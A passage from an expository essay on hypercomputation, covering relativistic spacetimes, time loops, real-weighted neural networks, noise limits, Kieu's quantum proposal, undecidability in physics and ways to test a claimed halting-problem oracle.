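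Welch's *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes* shows which problems this arrangement could decide. If the computer may send any finite number of signals, with no limit fixed in advance, it can keep correcting its earlier answers, and the observer can decide exactly the problems that a Turing machine with a halting oracle can. With a fixed limit on the number of signals, the observer can decide only some of those problems.

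Hogarth had already described spacetimes in which a machine could decide every statement of arithmetic. To find out whether a program halts on every input, for example, one could use an endless series of regions, each of which gives its own computer endless time. The first region tests input 0 and, if the program halts, signals the second to test input 1, and so on. If the program runs for ever on some input, the region testing that input signals the final observer. Welch extended this method beyond arithmetic and proved that every such spacetime has some limit on what it can decide. But these spacetimes are mathematical constructions, made by removing points or lines from flat spacetime and stretching time around the gaps. The case for a physical machine rests mainly on the rotating black hole.

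### Could the observer survive to get the answer?

The observer sees an infinite future in a finite time, so late signals arrive squeezed together and with enormously increased energy, an effect called blueshift. John Earman and John Norton showed that if the computer sends a steady beam forever, the total energy the observer receives is infinite. Etesi and Németi reply that their computer sends one short message or none, but this does not address the other light that falls into the hole. For that light, they cite calculations by Lior Burko and Amos Ori in which the effects on the observer stay finite. They admit that the radiation might create intense showers of particles and that the question needs more work.

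The inner horizon also may not exist in a real black hole. The exact solution describes a hole that nothing has ever disturbed. Near the inner horizon, even a tiny disturbance grows without limit and turns the horizon into a singularity. Etesi and Németi answer that the singularity is probably weak. For a hole of ten million solar masses, disturbed a million years earlier, Ori estimated that an object crossing the singularity would stretch or shrink by at most one part in 10⁵⁵.

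The disturbance also casts doubt on whether the observer can get through at all. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds, roughly, that in any realistic and stable spacetime the state of the universe at one time determines everything else. This kind of determinism fails in every Malament–Hogarth spacetime. Stannett (2008), in *The Computational Status of Physics*, regarded the conjecture as an objection to Hogarth's machines but thought that slowly rotating black holes escaped it. Etesi, one of the original proponents, was less hopeful. *A proof of the Geroch–Horowitz–Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (Etesi, 2012) counted rotating black holes among the apparently unstable exceptions, and suggested that small disturbances turn their inner horizons into real singularities. If so, the hypercomputer is possible only in a mathematical solution that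 never occurs exactly in nature. Etesi also proposed a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis restricted to stable classical systems, and argued that, given some further assumptions, it is roughly equivalent to cosmic censorship.

The computer would also need power for every step, and ever more memory to run for ever without repeating itself. With a fixed memory it would eventually return to an earlier state, like the one-gigabyte computer, and endless time would be no use. Etesi and Németi set such shortages aside by distinguishing what a physical theory permits from what is available in our universe. Their claim concerns only classical general relativity, and they make a strong case that this theory doesn't imply the physical Church–Turing thesis. But the thesis is about real devices, which would still face these shortages.

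Etesi and Németi also concede that quantum effects, which they left out, might prevent the plan from working. Black holes are expected to evaporate in a finite time, after which the computer would have nothing to signal into. The last signals would also arrive so close together that the observer's clock would have to measure intervals shorter than the Planck time.

### A limit on how much time anyone can gain

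In April 2026 two physicists turned such quantum effects into a numerical limit. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, define the time gain α as the computer's running time divided by the observer's waiting time. Their simplest case uses flat spacetime, with no black holes. There the observer gains time by accelerating away, and the computer coasts to a later meeting point. In units where the speed of light, Planck's constant (divided by 2π) and Boltzmann's constant all equal 1, the derivation runs:

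1. The observer accelerates steadily at a rate a for a time τ on their own clock. Seen from where they started, they take a time sinh(aτ)/a to cover a distance (cosh(aτ) − 1)/a. Here sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and cosh(x) is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2.
2. The computer coasts in a straight line to the same place and arrives at the same moment. The time on a coasting clock is the square root of (time² − distance²), which here simplifies to (2/a) × sinh(aτ/2).
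3. Dividing by τ gives the gain, α = sinh(aτ/2) / (aτ/2).
4. Quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, with a temperature of a/2π. This is the Unruh effect. An observer who can survive temperatures up to T can therefore accelerate at no more than 2πT.
5. Putting a = 2πT into the formula gives α = sinh(πTτ) / (πTτ). For positive x, sinh(x)/x is always less than eˣ, so

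ln α ≤ πTτ

The logarithm counts "e-folds", the number of times the gain has grown by a factor of e, about 2.72. In ordinary units the limit is πk_BT/ħ e-folds per second, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an observer who can survive 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ e-folds per second.

This limit is extremely generous. After one second, the permitted gain is a number with more than 50 trillion digits. Reaching it would take an acceleration of about 7.4 × 10²² metres per second squared, over 10²¹ times the Earth's surface gravity, which would destroy any observer long before the heat did. At an acceleration equal to the Earth's gravity, the Unruh temperature is only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin. Someone who kept that up for 20 years on their own clock would give the computer about 29,500 years to run.

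The limit therefore rules out an infinite gain but allows a very large one. A finite gain, however large, isn't enough to solve the halting problem, because a program still running when the observer returns might stop later.

A large gain could matter for a problem that is merely slow to solve. Each variable added to a satisfiability problem doubles the number of settings to try, but since the gain grows exponentially with the waiting time, the observer would in principle have to wait only slightly longer. But the observer's energy, as seen from the starting point, also grows exponentially, in proportion to cosh(aτ). After the 20-year journey it would be about 460 million times the energy contained in the observer's mass, and the computer would still need energy for every step it took.

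Borsten and Kim then examine curved spacetimes, including some with the Malament–Hogarth property. In anti-de Sitter space, an idealised universe that physicists often use to study quantum gravity, a computer can accelerate towards the edge and experience endless time while the observer waits for a finite time. But the acceleration exposes the computer to radiation at a temperature T. Although particles with an energy far above T are rare, over an endless time one is almost certain to hit the computer. If the computer can survive collisions up to an energy E, it lasts for a finite time of roughly e^(E/T).

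A rotating black hole poses a different problem, because it evaporates. Borsten and Kim use the swampland conjectures, which are proposed conditions on any theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, to argue that no conserved charge could stop the evaporation permanently. Surrounding the hole with radiation at its own temperature could keep it from evaporating, but the radiation would eventually destroy the orbiting computer. A single plunge could still beat the rate that holds in flat spacetime, because a fast enough observer falls from the outer horizon to the inner one in as short a time as they like. Borsten and Kim rule out only repeated plunges. They rely on the no-transmission principle, Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz's proposal that the inner horizon burns up anyone who tries to cross it, whereas Etesi and Németi had hoped that the observer could get the answer and survive.

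These arguments differ in strength. The flat-spacetime limit follows directly from relativity and the Unruh effect, while the survival time in anti-de Sitter space is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The black-hole case depends on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. It depends on them most for a hole with the maximum possible rotation or charge, because such a hole has a temperature of zero and doesn't heat the computer, so only the no-transmission principle prevents an infinite gain. Borsten and Kim have ruled out the best-known routes, but they haven't proved that no spacetime allows another.

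They also leave out observers made purely of information. If a machine could scan a person's mind, send it to a distant mirror as a light signal and rebuild it on its return, the person would experience no time during the trip. Quantum teleportation might do the same for a mind that can't be copied as ordinary data. The gain, as Borsten and Kim define it, would then have no limit. In flat spacetime this still wouldn't decide the halting problem, because the light returns after a finite time, in which the computer can take only finitely many steps.

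### Computers in time loops

Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past. Nobody knows whether such time loops can exist, and making one seems to require exotic conditions such as regions of negative energy. If a computer in a loop ran for as long as it needed and then sent its answer back to the start, the answer would become part of the past that produced it, so the whole history would have to be consistent. Suppose that a computer receives one bit from the future, reverses it and sends it back. The bit it sends must be the same as the bit it received, so neither 0 nor 1 gives a consistent history.

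In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a rule that avoids the contradiction. The loop can contain a probability distribution instead of a definite bit, provided that the computer's operation leaves the distribution unchanged. Such a distribution is called a fixed point. For the computer that reverses its bit, the fixed point is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, since swapping the two leaves the probabilities the same.

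The rule would make time loops solve hard problems without any search. Suppose the loop carries a setting of the variables in a formula. If the setting makes the formula true, the computer sends it back unchanged. If not, it sends back the next setting on a list, going back to the first after the last. When the formula has a solution, any probability on a failed setting moves along the list until it reaches a successful one and stays there, so the only fixed points consist of solutions. A correct answer appears in the loop although nobody has worked it out, as if Shakespeare had written down *Hamlet* from the dictation of a time traveller who was reading Shakespeare's published play. Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2008 that loops of polynomial size solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory.

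Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, studied loops that can carry a text of any length. Some computations then have no fixed point. For example, if the computer receives a number and sends back that number plus 1, every probability distribution over the numbers shifts upward, so none stays the same. They therefore allowed only computations that have a fixed point, and showed that a computer with such a loop can decide whether any program halts.

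The loop carries a transcript, a complete record of the program's run up to some step. The computer reads it and follows three rules:

- If the transcript shows the program halting, send it back unchanged and output "halts".
- If the transcript is correct but the program hasn't halted yet, output "runs for ever" and toss a fair coin. On heads, add one more step and send the result back. On tails, send back the starting transcript, which contains no steps.
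- If the text isn't a correct transcript, output "runs for ever" and send back the starting transcript.

Suppose a program halts at its second step. Let p₀ be the probability of the starting transcript, which has no steps, and p₁ the probability of the transcript with one step. The one-step transcript can come only from heads on the starting transcript, so p₁ = p₀/2. The starting transcript comes from tails on either of the two, so p₀ = (p₀ + p₁)/2, which means p₀ = p₁. Both equations hold only if p₀ and p₁ are 0, so the halting transcript has probability 1 and the computer outputs "halts". The result is the same however many steps the program takes to halt, because probability keeps moving into the halting transcript and never leaves it.

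If the program never halts, every correct transcript is unfinished. Half of the total probability returns to the start at each pass, so the starting transcript has probability 1/2. Each longer transcript has half the probability of the one before, so the t-th transcript, counting the starting one as the first, has probability 2⁻ᵗ. These probabilities add up to 1, and no other distribution is consistent, so the computer always outputs "runs for ever". On average, the transcript in the loop is only one step long.

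The loop must still have no fixed size limit, because when a program halts, the transcript has to contain its entire run, however long that is. Aaronson and colleagues prove that if every problem had to have a fixed point with a computable limit on its average length, the loops could decide only what a Turing machine can.

A loop can decide everything that a machine with a halting oracle can, by carrying a transcript for each question the machine asks the oracle. It can't decide more, even with a quantum computer inside. In the proof of this limit, a machine with a halting oracle searches through approximate fixed points and asks the oracle whether repeated passes round the loop would ever move each one far away. A candidate that never moves far is close to a true fixed point, and the machine can read the answer from it.

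All of this assumes Deutsch's rule, which other physicists have disputed. In 2009 Charles Bennett and colleagues objected that the rule conflicts with the usual meaning of probability. Normally, if a device receives one of two inputs with equal chances, its output is an even mixture of the outputs for each. Under Deutsch's rule the output may differ from that mixture, so we can't assume that a loop that answers each question correctly will still do so when the question is chosen at random. They proposed allowing only loops that receive no input from the rest of the universe, but such loops could hardly compute anything. Aaronson and colleagues think this restriction is too drastic, and reply that nearly every theory of time loops has the same problem with probability.

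In 2011 Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a rival rule, which gives different answers because it keeps only the runs in which the loop ends in the state in which it began. Aaronson and colleagues show that if every run has to stop eventually, loops of this kind compute nothing beyond a Turing machine. If runs that never stop may also be ignored, the halting problem becomes easy. With probability 1%, the machine stops at once and outputs "runs for ever". Otherwise it runs the program and outputs "halts" if the program stops. When the program does halt, 99% of the runs give the right answer. When it doesn't, the only runs left are those that output "runs for ever". But the infinite work now lies in discarding the runs that never stop, and nobody has explained how a physical process could do that.

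Deutsch himself doubted that time loops would give anyone such powers. His rule applies to everything in the loop, including the computer, and this whole system may have fixed points unrelated to the program. For example, the circuit boards might have melted, and the broken computer might travel round the loop unchanged. Engineers can normally make such failures very unlikely, but in a time loop a failure might be the easiest consistent history. Aaronson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the laws of physics always allow such a history. If they do, a time loop could satisfy Deutsch's rule without deciding whether a program halts.

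## Machines that would use non-computable quantities

Other proposed hypercomputers would run for a finite time but use a number with infinitely many digits. If a voltage, or the strength of a connection between two neurons, had exactly the right value, its digits could contain the answer to every instance of the halting problem, and a simple machine could read them off.

Such a value would have to be non-computable. A real number, which is any point on the continuous number line, is computable if a Turing machine can print its digits endlessly, one after another, as it can for 1/3 or π. Almost all real numbers are non-computable, because there are vastly more real numbers than Turing machines. Since physicists describe nature with real numbers, it is reasonable to ask whether a machine could exploit the non-computable ones.

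### Neural networks with real weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out what a neural network could compute if its weights could be any real numbers. The network Siegelmann describes in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* has a fixed number of neurons, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each neuron multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights and adds up the results, together with a constant. The total becomes the neuron's new value, except that a total below 0 is set to 0 and a total above 1 is set to 1. The neurons feed back into one another, so the network can run for as many steps as a task requires.

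If the weights are rational (fractions of whole numbers), these networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute. The digits of a neuron's value serve as the tape, and their number can grow as the network runs. Siegelmann and Sontag found a universal network with 886 neurons. If the weights can be any real numbers, some networks can decide the halting problem, even when only one weight is irrational.

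To construct that weight, number all the programs, and let hᵢ be 1 if program i halts and 0 if it runs forever. Then define

w = (2h₁ + 1)/4 + (2h₂ + 1)/4² + (2h₃ + 1)/4³ + …

In base 4, the i-th digit of w is 3 if program i halts and 1 if it doesn't. If programs 1 and 4 halt but 2 and 3 run forever, w begins 0.3113, which is about 0.84 in ordinary decimals. The network reads the answers as follows:

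1. If the first digit is 1, w lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If it is 3, w lies between 5/6 and 1. One neuron calculates 4w − 2, which is at most 0 in the first case and more than 1 in the second. After the cut-off, its value is exactly h₁.
2. Another neuron calculates 4w − 2h₁ − 1. This removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left, so the answer for program 2 now comes first.
3. The network repeats these steps until it reaches the program in question, and outputs that answer.

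The number w is well defined, and a Turing machine can approach it. Ord describes the method for a binary version. The machine starts with every digit set to "runs forever", takes turns running all the programs, and corrects a program's digit when that program halts. But nobody can tell which of the uncorrected digits are final.

With exponential time, the same trick gives a network for every decision problem, because a weight's digits can encode the answers for all possible inputs in order. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so the network may need about 2ⁿ rounds to reach the right digit.

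### What the networks could do quickly

In polynomial time, networks with real weights can decide exactly the problems in a class called P/poly. Siegelmann explains this class by imagining an all-knowing adviser who helps a Turing machine limited to polynomial time. The adviser must give the same advice for all inputs of length n, and the number of bits may grow no faster than a polynomial in n. These restrictions prevent the adviser from supplying the answer for each input. For example, the adviser might have 10,000 bits to help with all of the roughly 10³⁰ inputs of length 100.

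The networks can solve every problem in P/poly in polynomial time, because the digits of one weight can store the advice for input lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a network can read as much of it as it needs in that time. They can solve no other problems in polynomial time. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the first q steps of a network depend only on a number of digits proportional to q, and a Turing machine given those digits as advice can imitate the network.

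Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) point out in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* that P/poly contains a version of the halting problem in which a row of i ones stands for program i. There is only one such input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to decide it. Yet most researchers believe that satisfiability, which is decidable, is outside P/poly. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. A machine with a non-computable weight might therefore solve an undecidable problem quickly and still be unable to solve satisfiability quickly.

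### Where the answers come from

The network can output the answers only because they were already in the weight. Martin Davis made this objection in a 2002 exchange on a mailing list for logicians. *Precision and Turing-computability* (Costa, 2002) had cited Siegelmann's networks as systems that can compute non-computable functions. Davis (2002) replied, "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs", and called Siegelmann's work misleading. He noted that networks whose weights are computable real numbers compute only what Turing machines can.

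Costa answered that the inputs are finite and ordinary, since the weights belong to the machine. Costa considered the exact match with P/poly the interesting result and did not claim that anyone could build such a computer. Davis replied that the weights are in effect inputs, whatever Siegelmann calls them. Davis is right on the main point, because the weight is a number that serves as an oracle. The match with P/poly is a theorem about how much a supply of non-computable digits would help, but it gives no reason to think that such a supply exists.

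Siegelmann replies that nobody has to know the digits or write them down. The planets move according to the exact values of their masses and of the gravitational constant G, although nobody can measure those values exactly. The ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's would be a better example than G, whose digits depend on the choice of units. But even if that ratio were non-computable, it would be useful only if we could decode the answers to some definite problem from its digits.

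Siegelmann also suggests that a network could learn its weights while it runs, because the early steps need only a few digits of each weight. But if the learning is an ordinary program working on computable data, the digits it produces are computable too. Broersma and colleagues make a similar point about a later design by Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann, in which the weights are always rational but change over time. The sequence of changes comes from outside the network, so it is a form of advice.

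Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, describe a universe that would supply the answers without anyone putting them in. Two ordinary machines share a tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s, and the time between steps varies. It is a fact of nature in this universe that the intervals make the tape read 1, then a 0 if the first Turing machine halts, then another 1, then a 0 if the second halts, and so on. The example shows that Davis's objection can't prove hypercomputers impossible, although Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, rightly objects that an imaginary universe shows nothing about what anyone can build. Davis never thought his objection could prove this. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, quote him answering "Of course not" to his own question of whether we can exclude a physical realisation of an uncomputable quantity.

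Ending the dispute by defining an observable quantity as a computable one would exclude hypercomputers without telling us anything about nature. A commenter makes this point on *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog.

Broersma and colleagues question whether physical quantities have all the properties of the real numbers used to model them. Ecologists use real numbers to model population size, although a population is always a whole number of individuals. Equations for fluids treat water as continuous, although it consists of molecules. A successful theory's use of real numbers is therefore weak evidence that the quantities it describes have infinitely many meaningful digits.

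### What noise leaves

Even if nature contained the weight w, the machine would have to preserve it exactly. Each round of reading multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one part in a billion grows to about 1 after 15 rounds. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, and a weight set with the same precision would hold about 30 answers. Reading 1,000 answers would require precision to about 600 decimal places.

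Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that a network whose neurons are disturbed by noise at every step can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. This holds for any reasonable kind of noise, however weak, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers, the running time is unlimited, and the answers need only be right with some fixed probability above one half. A finite automaton can tell whether a row of 1s has even length, but it can't check whether an arbitrarily long formula has as many opening brackets as closing ones, because it would have to count without limit.

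The noise blurs neighbouring values together, so only finitely many of the network's states can be told apart. If the noise never moves a value by more than some small amount, a suitable network can still simulate any given finite automaton perfectly. Maass and Sontag found that with Gaussian noise, which occasionally produces a large error, a network can't even reliably store whether its input began with a 0. Siegelmann accepts that such noise can reduce the networks to machines that retain only the last few symbols they read.

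These theorems also rule out the power of an ordinary Turing machine, yet computers work well with noisy electronic components. A computer stores each bit as one of two widely separated voltages and corrects small errors before they add up. When it needs to store more, it uses more memory cells, whereas Siegelmann's network has to pack more digits into the same neurons. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) use a less strict test, in which an analogue computation has to survive disturbances that may be as small as necessary. Machines that pass this test have exactly the power of Turing machines, so the extra power from real weights disappears under both tests.

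A machine could instead measure the special quantity one digit at a time and do everything else digitally. Broersma and colleagues report that Edwin Beggs and others analysed idealised experiments for measuring quantities such as position or mass. In every case, the time needed to obtain the next digit grew exponentially with the number of digits. Beggs and colleagues conjecture that this is true of all reasonable physical theories. If so, measurement would be very slow, but the machine could still compute things a Turing machine can't if the quantity really had a non-computable sequence of digits.

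### Finite states and local causes

A more general argument aims to show that the digits cannot be there. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information a region of space can contain. If the region has radius R and contains energy E, the number of bits is at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is vastly more than any computer stores, but it is finite, so no object of that size can hold all the digits of w in a form that anyone could read.

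A machine might get around the limit by growing, as a Turing machine does when it uses more tape. But Gandy's theorem about machines with a minimum part size and a maximum signal speed also covers machines that grow. Copeland and Shagrir set out the conditions, and the central idea is as follows:

1. The machine consists of parts of limited size, and there are only finitely many kinds of part.
2. What happens to a part in one step depends only on its neighbourhood, because no signal can arrive from further away in time.
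3. A neighbourhood contains a limited number of parts, so there are only finitely many possible neighbourhoods.
4. The law that governs the machine is therefore a finite table, which lists what happens in each kind of neighbourhood.
5. A Turing machine can store this table and apply it everywhere in turn, even if millions of parts change at once.

Bekenstein's limit supports the assumption that there are finitely many kinds of part, and relativity supports the limit on signals. Together they make a good case for the physical Church–Turing thesis, but each premise has a weakness. Bekenstein derived his limit from thought experiments about black holes. Horacio Casini proved a version of it from quantum field theory in 2008, but nobody has tested the limit experimentally, and its exact form under strong gravity is still uncertain. Gandy's argument also requires the same table to apply at all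 times and places. This requirement fails in Copeland and Shagrir's imaginary universe because the machines' timing follows no computable rule.

Gandy's theorem is also about machines whose present state determines the next one, while quantum mechanics gives only probabilities. Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek proved a quantum version in 2012. But a quantum law contains real numbers that determine the probabilities, and a Turing machine can calculate with them only if they are computable. Bekenstein's limit restricts how many states we can tell apart, but an object with only two distinguishable states could still switch between them with a non-computable probability.

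This gap is much too small to make a hypercomputer likely. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, argued that Turing's model covers every device that follows the known laws of physics, so the burden of proof lies heavily on anyone who claims otherwise. Ord (2004) agreed that physical findings can shift the burden of proof, but thought it useful to ask which parts of quantum mechanics or relativity might allow hypercomputation. Ruling out hypercomputation might require precise new claims about the limits of measurement. The two positions are compatible. The question is worth studying, and a company that says it has a hypercomputer should still have to provide extraordinary evidence.

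### Coin tosses

In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a computer with a random-number generator can solve only problems that a Turing machine can also solve, even though endless coin tossing almost certainly produces a non-computable sequence.

A problem is decidable if a program that tosses fair coins gives the right answer to every instance with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary computer can find that answer without tossing coins. It lists all possible sequences of t tosses, runs the program on each, and adds up the probability of each answer. It does this for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one answer has a total above 1/2. That answer must be right, because a wrong answer's total is at most 1/3, and the search must end, because the right answer's total eventually exceeds 1/2.

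The theorem also applies to an unknown constant of nature, if its digits are as random as coin tosses. Suppose such digits had a nonzero chance of enabling a program to decide the halting problem. There are only countably many programs, so at least one program would have to work for a nonzero share of digit sequences. For some finite opening stretch of digits, that program would then work with more than half of all possible continuations. We could store that opening in an ordinary computer and have it take a majority vote over the continuations, as before. The computer would then decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So almost no real number would enable a program to decide the halting problem, even though almost all real numbers are non-computable.

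Nayebi notes that the 1956 theorem applies to a biased coin only if the probability of heads, p, is computable, because otherwise the ordinary computer can't add up the probabilities. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's research group, describes a network with rational weights and a coin whose p is non-computable. Each toss gives just a 0 or a 1, so no neuron ever handles p. The network can still do more than a Turing machine, because it can estimate p from the share of heads over many tosses.

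This design tolerates noise in the rest of the machine, so it is harder to dismiss than a non-computable weight. But estimating the coin's bias, p, is extremely slow. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so each further binary digit requires about four times as many tosses. Fifty binary digits would take roughly 10³⁰ tosses, and the bias would have to stay constant to 50 binary places throughout. The digits of p would also have to encode something useful, and no known law of physics provides a probability with that property.

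### Quantum computers and Kieu's proposal

Quantum computers also use randomness, but the ones that companies are building cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. The state of n quantum bits, or qubits, is a list of 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each result. Every operation changes the list by a fixed rule, and an ordinary computer can apply the same rule to any precision required. For 300 qubits the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so simulating them this way is impossible in practice. But the list is finite, and computability theory puts no limit on time or memory.

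Quantum computers may change how fast some problems can be solved. They can factor large numbers in polynomial time, while the best published methods for ordinary computers take much longer. Borsten and Kim note that researchers widely expect quantum mechanics to violate a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis that concerns efficient computation. A company that says its quantum computer goes "beyond Turing machines" may mean only that it is faster.

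The physicist Tien Kieu did propose a quantum hypercomputer, in the early 2000s. It was meant to solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. De Mol and colleagues describe how Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson did much of the work of proving that no algorithm can do this. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. For any program, one can write down an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts, so a machine that solved Hilbert's tenth problem would also decide the halting problem. Kieu's procedure was:

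1. Move all the terms of the equation to one side and square the result. The square can never be negative, and it is 0 exactly when the chosen numbers solve the equation.
2. Set up a quantum system with one state for each choice of numbers, and make the energy of that state equal to the square.
3. Start with a simpler system in its ground state, the state of lowest energy, and slowly change it into this one. According to the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, a system that changes slowly enough stays in its ground state.
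4. Measure the final state. If its energy is 0, the equation has a solution, and otherwise it has none.

The difficulty is knowing how slowly to change the system. If it changes too fast, it may leave the ground state, and a positive energy at the end would not show that the equation has no solution. Gandy had raised a general form of this problem in an unpublished manuscript of 1993, which Copeland and Shagrir quote. He claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine to answer the halting question for every program up to number J without knowing a limit on how long the halting programs among them run. Anyone who knew that limit could answer the question without the machine, as could anyone who knew the right Busy Beaver number. Gandy's claim is not a theorem, and he offered it as a challenge.

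Kieu answered that running the machine would reveal the limit. It would be run more and more slowly, many times at each speed, until a single state turned up in more than half of the runs. Kieu argued that this state had to be the ground state. There was good reason to doubt this test, because if an ordinary computer can simulate the process closely enough at each speed, it can apply the same test to its simulations and decide Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible.

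In 2006 the mathematician Warren Smith refuted the test by constructing small quantum systems that, when they change at certain speeds, end up with a probability far above one half in a state that is not the ground state. A user who followed Kieu's rule would stop there and could report that an equation has no solution when it has one. Without a valid rule for stopping, the procedure is no better than running a program and waiting. The design also requires a system with infinitely many energy levels that follow the polynomial exactly, and no real system has unlimited energy or precision.

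### Undecidable questions about physical systems

Physicists have also found undecidable problems about matter, but these are not evidence that matter can solve undecidable problems. The best-known example concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf studied idealised materials made of a flat, endless grid of quantum particles. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible rule for how neighbouring particles interact, whether the material has a gap. Their proof builds a Turing machine into the interactions so that whether the material has a gap depends on whether the machine halts.

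A laboratory could not use such a material to decide the halting problem, because the theorem is about an infinitely large grid and any real sample is finite. An ordinary computer can, in principle, calculate the energies of a finite sample. As the sample gets larger, the gap may seem to persist and then vanish at some enormous size, and no algorithm can calculate in advance how large a sample is needed to tell whether it will. Similarly, the halting problem is undecidable, but a laptop doesn't solve it by running a program.

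In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues use such results to argue that the universe can't be a computer simulation. They assume that a final theory of physics would be a finite, consistent set of axioms strong enough to express arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the theory's language could not be proved from its axioms. Faizal and colleagues take some of these statements to describe physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes. They conclude that a complete theory needs a non-algorithmic way of certifying truths, and that no simulation could reproduce it, because every simulation runs an algorithm.

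In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that this confuses proving facts about a system with running it. Redden's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can work out each generation from the last without answering this question.

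Redden's reply succeeds because unprovable truths would prevent a simulation only if what happens next in nature depended on the answer to an undecidable question. Faizal and colleagues do say that non-algorithmic truths operate in nature, and they cite undecidable properties such as the spectral gap as evidence. But the undecidability results concern what an algorithm can work out about idealised infinite systems, and nobody has observed a physical process that depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

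Redden goes too far in saying that the Church–Turing thesis is why nobody has shown that a hypercomputer could be physically built. The thesis is only about what people can compute by following rules, so it can't rule out a physical device. Redden also hasn't shown that the universe can be simulated. If the digits of some constant of nature encoded the halting problem, and physical events depended on enough of those digits, no Turing machine could reproduce all those events.

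## Checking the answers of a claimed hypercomputer

No known law of physics provides a hypercomputer, but no theorem forbids one, so someone might still claim to have one. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, recall that Martin Davis imagined in his 1958 textbook an extraterrestrial visitor bringing a device that computes a non-computable function, and asked how we could exclude this. Davis thought there were fairly convincing reasons to believe it would never happen. Suppose it does, and the device is a sealed box that takes any program and prints "halts" or "never halts".

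### Which mistakes we could catch

| The box prints | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Running the program until it stops | A proof that it never stops |
| "Never halts" | A proof that it never stops | Running the program until it stops |

If a claimed hypercomputer prints "never halts" for a program that does halt, anyone can find the mistake by running the program for long enough. But if it prints "halts" for a program that runs forever, running the program will never expose the mistake, and there may be no proof that the program runs forever.

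We could ask the box to print the number of steps along with every "halts". If the program is still running after that many steps, the box was wrong, so every mistake of either kind would show up eventually. But the number may be too long to print. The record six-state machine halts after a number of steps whose digits would not fit in the observable universe. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out another problem. We can read only finitely many digits at a time, so a faulty box could answer "halts" for a program that never halts and then print digits forever. We would never know whether the number was about to end.

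### A practical sequence of tests

A customer who wanted to test the box could go through four stages.

**Known cases.** Leitsch and colleagues suggest using problems that are easy to set and check but hard to solve. For example, the customer multiplies two secret 500-digit primes to get N, then writes a program that tries every number from 2 up to some limit K, stops if one of them divides N, and otherwise loops forever. The program halts exactly when the smaller prime is no bigger than K, which the customer knows. Anyone else would have to learn something about the factors of N, which would take far too long with the best published methods for ordinary computers. If K is equally likely to fall on either side of the smaller prime, a box that guessed would get 100 such questions right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Passing would be impressive, but it wouldn't prove hypercomputation, because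 factoring is decidable and a large quantum computer could pass too.

The customer can record the box's answers about open cases, such as the unsettled six-state machines, and check them when somebody publishes a proof. The box can't look up these answers, since no proof exists yet. The customer should also compare them with what experts would guess. Every expert would guess that Antihydra and similar machines never halt, so the box should get little credit for agreeing.

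**Related questions.** For any program p, a tester can write two more programs that run p and count its steps. The first halts if p stops after an even number of steps, the second halts if p stops after an odd number, and otherwise each runs forever. The tester then asks the box whether each of the three programs halts. If p halts, exactly one of the other two does, and if p never halts, neither does. Only three of the eight possible sets of answers are therefore consistent, and any other set proves that the box has made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which answer is wrong. Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, when they don't know the correct output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys this and similar methods. Passing the test doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a box that always prints "never halts"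 will also pass.

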